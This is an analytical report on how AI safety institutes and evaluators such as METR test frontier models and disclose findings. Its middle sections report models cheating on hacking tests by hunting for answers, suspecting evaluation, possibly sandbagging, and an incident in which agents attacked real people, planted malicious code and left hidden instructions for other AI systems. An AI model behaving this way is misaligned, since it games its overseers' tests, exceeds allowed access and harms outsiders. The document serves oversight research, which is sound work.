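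A token cap hides the most worrying abilities first, because longer tasks need more computing. The institute estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so a tester who keeps the same cap from year to year will underestimate each generation by more than the last.

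Cost only partly explains low token limits. In March the institute put the average cost of an attempt with a 50-million-token limit at around $10, so five attempts at each of the 71 challenges would cost about $3,600. Time before a release is often scarcer than money, though tasks lasting weeks would cost far more.

The finding may not apply to every kind of danger. Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running an attack to see whether it succeeds. On a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual computing budget. None of the seven test sets covered help with biological weapons, where a model often can't check whether its advice would work.

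The statement "we found no dangerous ability" means little unless the test's budget is also reported. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, it is only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. If the score had levelled off well before the limit, the statement deserves more confidence, although a different method might still have drawn out more ability. The institute now tests at several budgets and recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budget, which would give attackers almost no help.

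### Cheating

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the testing software for the answer. The institute found such attempts in all its hacking evaluations.

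For the study, another AI model read the full record of each run and marked any attempt to cheat. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs for each of five models. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* puts the cheating rate at 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, which would be 67 and 37 runs. These are minimum figures, because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability.

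When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have sincerely misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the institute could not check the reasoning properly because it lacked full access to it. A developer that withholds this text therefore makes the institute's test results harder to verify.

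The institute wrote that staff manually review transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, no model cheated successfully in them. That is itself a negative finding, and reviewers can't rule out that they missed some cheating. CAISI, the other institute, has the same problem. It also found that agents can use their tools to cheat, and built software to search its old transcripts for examples.

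A positive finding is easier to check than a negative one, because no single transcript can show that a model lacks an ability. An expert who doubts that a model broke into a network can read the record of that run and see how it got in. But the institute warned that time pressure may prevent evaluators from checking enough. It cited METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as a case in which cheating significantly affected the results.

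Less obviously, cheating can make negative findings misleading. An agent that spends its whole budget looking for a shortcut is scored as failing, even though it might have solved the task honestly. A model that breaks into the testing software to steal the answer also fails, but the break-in demonstrates a dangerous skill.

### Evaluation awareness

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than being sure of it, and may not change how a model behaves. But testers who see good behaviour can no longer assume that the model would behave as well in ordinary use.

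Suppose an institute runs an alignment test 1,000 times and sees no misbehaviour, but in 960 of the runs the model mentions that it might be in a test. If suspicion has no effect on behaviour, all 1,000 runs are informative, and the true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 0.3%. If suspicion makes the model behave well, only the other 40 runs are informative, and the rate when the model does not suspect a test could be as high as 7%. Some of those 40 runs may be uninformative too, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

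A model that suspects it is being tested could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI published a comparison of ten methods for detecting it in December 2025.

Making tests more realistic helps only up to a point. In April 2026 the institute reported placing an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, on its research platform. Staff had tried to hide the agent's location from it, but it still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

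Bad behaviour in a test is harder to explain away than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recreation of the July test in which Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it thinks the situation is simulated.

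Experts who study the same models can disagree about why they behave well. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. The public is safer if the cause was improved training, but may not be if the models had become more aware of being tested.

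### Different versions of the same model

A result applies only to the version the institute tested. If UK AISI had tested only the older of its two versions of Mythos Preview, it could have truthfully said that "Mythos Preview" never completed the simulated attack on industrial equipment, even though the newer version did.

A positive finding can also become out of date, for instance if a developer adds filters after testing but before release. But it still shows what the underlying model can do, and so what an attacker might gain by getting past the filters or stealing the model.

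All these limits also apply to developers' own tests. UK AISI could read a company's unpublished results and accurately attest that they contained no sign of a dangerous ability, even though the company had stopped its tests too early or missed cheating. To guard against that, the institute would need the computing budgets, transcripts and the exact version of the model, as well as the scores.

### The July 2026 incident

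The institute made its own mistakes public in August 2026, when it disclosed that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had attacked real people and organisations during a hacking test. Staff had given the agents internet access to let them download tools, as a human attacker would.

One agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project and sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run harmful code. It also left hidden instructions where it thought other companies' AI systems might pick them up. AISI wrote that nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to contact outsiders.

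The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, three days before the institute noticed it. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. In several cases, however, an observant member of the public had prevented harm, and the institute admitted that the margin had been narrow.

The institute already had a warning. Its report on cheating, published four days before the activity began, described a model given a task that a configuration error had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, and set off a security alert. The institute responded by strengthening its own systems. In the July test, agents again had open internet access and, in some runs, a faulty task, and this time they targeted outsiders. The institute acknowledged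 that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation work could resume. With support from the NCSC, the institute had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs tests and their environments. It described this as the first phase of the work, and some work remained.

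The pause was bad for the public because OpenAI and Anthropic released several models during the roughly two months it lasted. Even without the dispute over Mythos 5.1, the institute might not have been able to run its most demanding hacking tests on that model before its release on 1 September.

### Trusting the institute with dangerous material

The incident is a reason for caution about giving UK AISI powerful models with their safeguards switched off, because the institute ran such models for three days without noticing what some of them were doing. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC as saying that detecting problems afterwards would not be enough and that such technology needs real-time oversight.

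This is weaker evidence about whether the institute can keep a developer's documents safe. The institute says no agent escaped from its sandbox or attacked the institute's other systems, and there is no public sign that any company's secrets leaked. Staff can also read a redacted incident file without running an AI agent. But an agent with access to confidential files might have sent them out by the same route, so the institute has good reason to keep developers' documents away from its test machines.

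Developers have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. UK AISI noticed its own incident within days, so the comparison gives little support to the idea that dangerous models are safer if they never leave the developer.

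### What the disclosure says about candour

UK AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after discovering the incident. It could not have kept the attacks secret for long, but it volunteered details that outsiders would have struggled to find, such as the faulty prompts and its failure to reconsider the risk. Anthropic later examined the model's behaviour separately and also counted nine runs in which Mythos 5 had overstepped. Anthropic also confirmed that open internet access was standard in the institute's hacking tests at the time.

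Other circumstances made the admission easier. Anthropic had disclosed three of its own incidents on 30 July, so the institute was not the only organisation in an embarrassing position. The institute also described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", a judgement that should come from someone else. Its later finding that the model's alignment was partly to blame shifts some responsibility from the institute to Anthropic, although the experiments behind that finding give it independent support.

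The institute's disclosure that it failed to monitor a test is good evidence that it will admit its own errors. It does not show whether the institute would contradict a developer about a confidential file, because the institute needed no company's permission to disclose its own failure.

In August the institute also said it was auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and intended to have METR carry out an independent review. No published results are known from either. METR's review would be the better check on the institute's candour, because METR could report anything the institute had left out.

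## What readers can infer from a statement or from silence

Developers make many safety claims, and the institutes comment publicly on very few of them, so readers have to interpret silence far more often than statements. A reader may take silence to mean that the institute knew of no serious problem, or that it could not confirm the claim. Either inference may be right, depending on how the institute decides what to publish.

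### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A company makes a safety claim, and readers think there is an 80% chance that it is sound. An institute has seen the unpublished evidence and always judges correctly whether the claim is sound. If the claim is sound, the institute confirms it half the time. If the claim is unsound, the institute says so 20% of the time. In all other cases, it publishes nothing.

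Out of 100 such claims, 80 are sound, and the institute stays silent on 40 of those 80. The other 20 are unsound, and it stays silent on 16 of them. Of the 56 claims it stays silent on, 40 are sound, so silence lowers the probability that a claim is sound from 0.80 to 40/56, or about 0.71.

If the institute contradicts 80% of unsound claims and nothing else changes, it is silent on the same 40 sound claims but on only four unsound ones. Silence then raises the probability that a claim is sound to 40/44, or about 0.91.

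Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the general result. If the institute confirms a share *c* of sound claims and contradicts a share *d* of unsound ones, then:

P(sound, given silence) = 0.8(1 − *c*) ÷ [0.8(1 − *c*) + 0.2(1 − *d*)]

Silence is good news when *d* is larger than *c*, bad news when it is smaller, and no news when the two are equal.

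| Publication policy | Sound claims confirmed | Unsound claims contradicted | Probability of soundness after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only confirms | 50% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Rarely contradicts | 50% | 20% | 0.71 |
| Equally ready to do either | 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Usually contradicts | 50% | 80% | 0.91 |
| Only contradicts | 0% | 80% | 0.95 |

A reader who doesn't know the institute's policy can't tell what its silence means. If the 20% and 80% policies seem equally likely, silence leaves the reader's probability at exactly 0.80, even though the institute knows the answer.

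Readers also need to know whether the institute examined the claim. If it examines only one claim in four, silence moves the probability to 0.79 under the 20% policy and 0.81 under the 80% policy. UK AISI's director therefore helped readers by acknowledging that the institute did not have access to Mythos 5.1.

Neither institute is known to have published a policy from which readers could estimate *c* and *d*. UK AISI promised in 2024 to publish "a select portion" of its results without explaining how it would select them, and its record contains too few cases for readers to work out the rule. Confirming a developer's claim carries less legal risk than contradicting it, so silence would be mildly bad news. CAISI is not known to have published a report devoted to an American model since mid-2025, so readers can infer almost nothing from its silence about any particular one.

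An institute could publish its policy without revealing any secrets. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, so readers would have reason to ask questions if a report did not appear. Outsiders might not notice if an institute broke its policy, but a leak or a later inquiry could expose the breach.

Statements need the same scrutiny as silence. If the institute in the example confirmed one in ten unsound claims, a confirmation would raise the probability that a claim is sound to about 0.95, not to certainty. If the institute would make a statement equally often about sound and unsound claims, that statement would leave the probability at 0.80, however reassuring the wording.

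### Borrowed credibility

When a developer reports that a government tested its model but doesn't give the result, readers can't tell from that statement alone whether the tests went well or badly. They may still trust the model more because the statement mentions a government.

In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI wrote that it had worked with the American and British institutes and with private testers "to add an additional layer of validation for key risks". The word "validation" suggests that the results supported the company, but the fact that testing took place does not show this. OpenAI added that it reports the testers' findings "where possible and relevant", so it chooses which findings to report. If a company tends to publish good results and omit bad ones, its mention of a test without the result is weak evidence that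 the result was bad.

*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, corrects this kind of impression about METR's early work, stating that METR "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". METR had worked under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the release. Readers therefore had no grounds to take METR's silence about those models as reassurance.

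*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that Google DeepMind often refers to third-party assessment without saying who did it, so outsiders cannot ask the assessors what they found.

A bare mention of an institute's testing has some value. A company that expected terrible results might not have let the testers in, and it takes a risk by naming an institute that could contradict it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) accept that confirming a review took place gives the public limited assurance. But they warn that it could also create "a false sense of security" if people treat taking part as evidence of good practice. They add that developers may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect favourable findings.

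A mention is much more useful when it includes the limits of the test. Readers of Transformer learned that UK AISI had been unable to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, so they knew which part of OpenAI's account lacked government evidence.

Financial regulation offers a partial remedy. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, a company that names an accountant as having certified part of a registration statement must file the accountant's written consent. An institute could similarly ask developers to let it approve any statement they make about its work, or it could publish its own alongside theirs.

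### Describing access and tests

An institute can describe the access it was given without revealing what it saw. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes a standard vocabulary for describing that access, with levels matched to the EU's code of practice. Hurel and colleagues also call for common tiers.

METR's reviewers already publish descriptions of how they carried out a review and what control the company had over it. In two short paragraphs of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that they had relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and that their review was "relatively lightweight". They also disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, that it made no redactions, and that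 they changed no conclusions while the company was checking the text. The veto matters even though Anthropic did not use it, because a reader who sees only published reviews cannot tell whether the company has blocked others.

An access statement cannot cover material the testers never knew existed, but it would help if the institute also listed the requests the developer refused. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests by default and give evaluators a specific reason for any refusal.

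An institute could also list its tests. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose and method of each test, the model's exact version and settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the evaluator should add that the model's score on similar questions would probably fall between 74% and 89%. Evaluators would withhold dangerous questions and working jailbreaks, and instead describe how they built and checked the test set.

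Both larger institutes have some connection to this proposal. The AI Security Institute summarises it on its website as "a case for maximum transparency", and CAISI produced a template for evaluation reports that the Canadian institute links to. The 2024 joint reports also show that the two larger institutes can publish lists of tests, with scores, for unreleased American models.

The Canadian institute concedes that overly rigid formats may encourage gaming. A developer that knows the list of tests can train its next model to do well on them, and an attacker can use the list to see which dangers nobody examined. Keeping the test questions private makes it harder to train for the tests, but it does not hide the gaps from attackers.

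Readers also cannot tell from a list of tests alone whether the tests were adequate. *Best Practice* (2026), joint guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain and the United States, explains how to choose and run automated tests but does not cover how to interpret the results.

### Judging redactions

METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 is the best precedent for confirming that a redaction is justified. Anthropic had removed five passages from the public version, and METR read all five. It assessed the redactions on four criteria:

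- their general nature and scope;
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons;
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether the hidden text mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

METR accepted the label "intellectual property protection" for four of the passages, although it noted that one of them contained commercially sensitive information and no intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth for "public safety reasons", and METR would have added "operational security" to that label. METR judged that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, but that part of one passage could have been released with little downside. In an earlier review, METR (2025) also found Anthropic's redactions justified on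 balance.

A government institute could also judge whether redactions were justified without revealing the hidden text. But unlike a redaction, an omission leaves no gap for readers to notice. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published the information that it gave only in private correspondence. In that correspondence, Anthropic said that one set of experiments, on whether the model could carry out a suspicious task without attracting attention, had methodological problems, and that an automated scan of its training environments had failed on 4% of them. METR mentioned both facts in its review, but a reader told only that the redactions were justified would not have learned of either.

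Evaluators can also describe what kind of material is missing. Sato, who works at METR, wrote in an online comment that the redactions in a METR report on an OpenAI model included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist". Sato also wrote that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. But in its November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

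### Recording disagreement

Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could publish unresolved disagreements with the developer alongside their findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) contains one such disagreement. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

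Another disagreement shows why a verdict of "true" or "false" can be too crude. In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An institute that could only confirm or deny the public sentence might have confirmed it, leaving readers unaware of how close the figure was to two.

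An institute could reveal less by grading its disagreements, as METR did for Opus 4.6. METR rated each objection minor, significant or critical by how much it threatened the report's main conclusion, and found none critical. It also marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a fundamental objection to publishing verdicts of any kind, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra writes that the science of losing control of AI is in its infancy, and that companies do not make structured claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or falsify. METR's November assessment supports this point, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR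 and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. When two groups of experts disagree over hidden evidence, readers cannot judge which group is right.

Cotra's argument is strongest against broad verdicts, such as "the risk is low". It is weaker against a narrow factual statement, such as "the redacted passage describes no escape from a test environment", because a careful reader of the passage could check the statement without a settled science of risk.

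### Publishing after a fixed delay

An institute could promise to publish its conclusions on a developer's main safety claims a year after each model's release. No known proposal would require this of either institute, and there is no clear precedent in AI. Charnock and colleagues come closest by calling for evaluators to report at least quarterly, but they don't propose a delay.

A closer precedent is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires the US Federal Reserve to name the banks that borrow from its discount window, its standing source of short-term loans, about two years after they borrow. The delay protects a bank whose customers might panic if they found out at once, and the public still learns about every loan. A fixed delay would also make an AI institute's silence easier to interpret, because readers could ignore silence before the deadline and would know that something had gone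 wrong if it continued afterward.

By the time a verdict arrived a year later, customers would have long since moved on to newer models. The verdict would still show whether the developer's earlier claims had been accurate, which would help readers judge its new ones. Some information would still need to be kept secret after a year, because a company may use the same filter design for several generations of models. The institute would then have to withhold some of the evidence when it published its conclusion.

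### A statement for every model

Financial auditors issue an opinion on the accounts of every listed American company each year, even when they find nothing wrong. If they cannot obtain enough evidence, they can issue a "disclaimer of opinion". An institute could similarly issue a verdict on every model it tests, chosen from a short standard list that includes "we cannot tell".

Charnock and colleagues describe a weaker version, in which an exit clause lets the developer block the findings but the purpose and dates of the review still become public. Readers would then at least have a complete list of reviews. But Charnock and colleagues oppose letting developers block findings, because the public might get only a statement that a review had occurred.

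The main objection to a fixed format is that readers would treat silence as an accusation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an institute issues a verdict on 95% of sound claims but only 50% of unsound ones, because developers with bad results use the exit clause. Out of 100 claims, 80 of them sound, it would be silent on four sound claims and ten unsound ones. A missing verdict would lower the probability that a claim was sound from 0.80 to 4/14, or about 0.29.

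Treating an institute's silence as a bad sign would be unfair to a developer whose model went untested for unrelated reasons. In 2026 those reasons included a White House request and UK AISI's suspension of its own riskiest tests. A developer that foresaw the damage to its reputation might refuse to be tested.

The pressure also has the benefit of encouraging disclosure. If readers assume the worst about silence, a developer with a mediocre result is better off letting the institute publish it. Readers then think even less of the developers that remain silent, so the developer with the next-worse result has a reason to publish too. Economists call this process unravelling. It breaks down when readers can't tell developers that are hiding bad results from those that are silent for innocent reasons, so the institute would have to give a reason for each missing verdict, such as "no access",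 "not enough time" or "blocked by the developer". Only the last would accuse the developer, and that accusation would be accurate.
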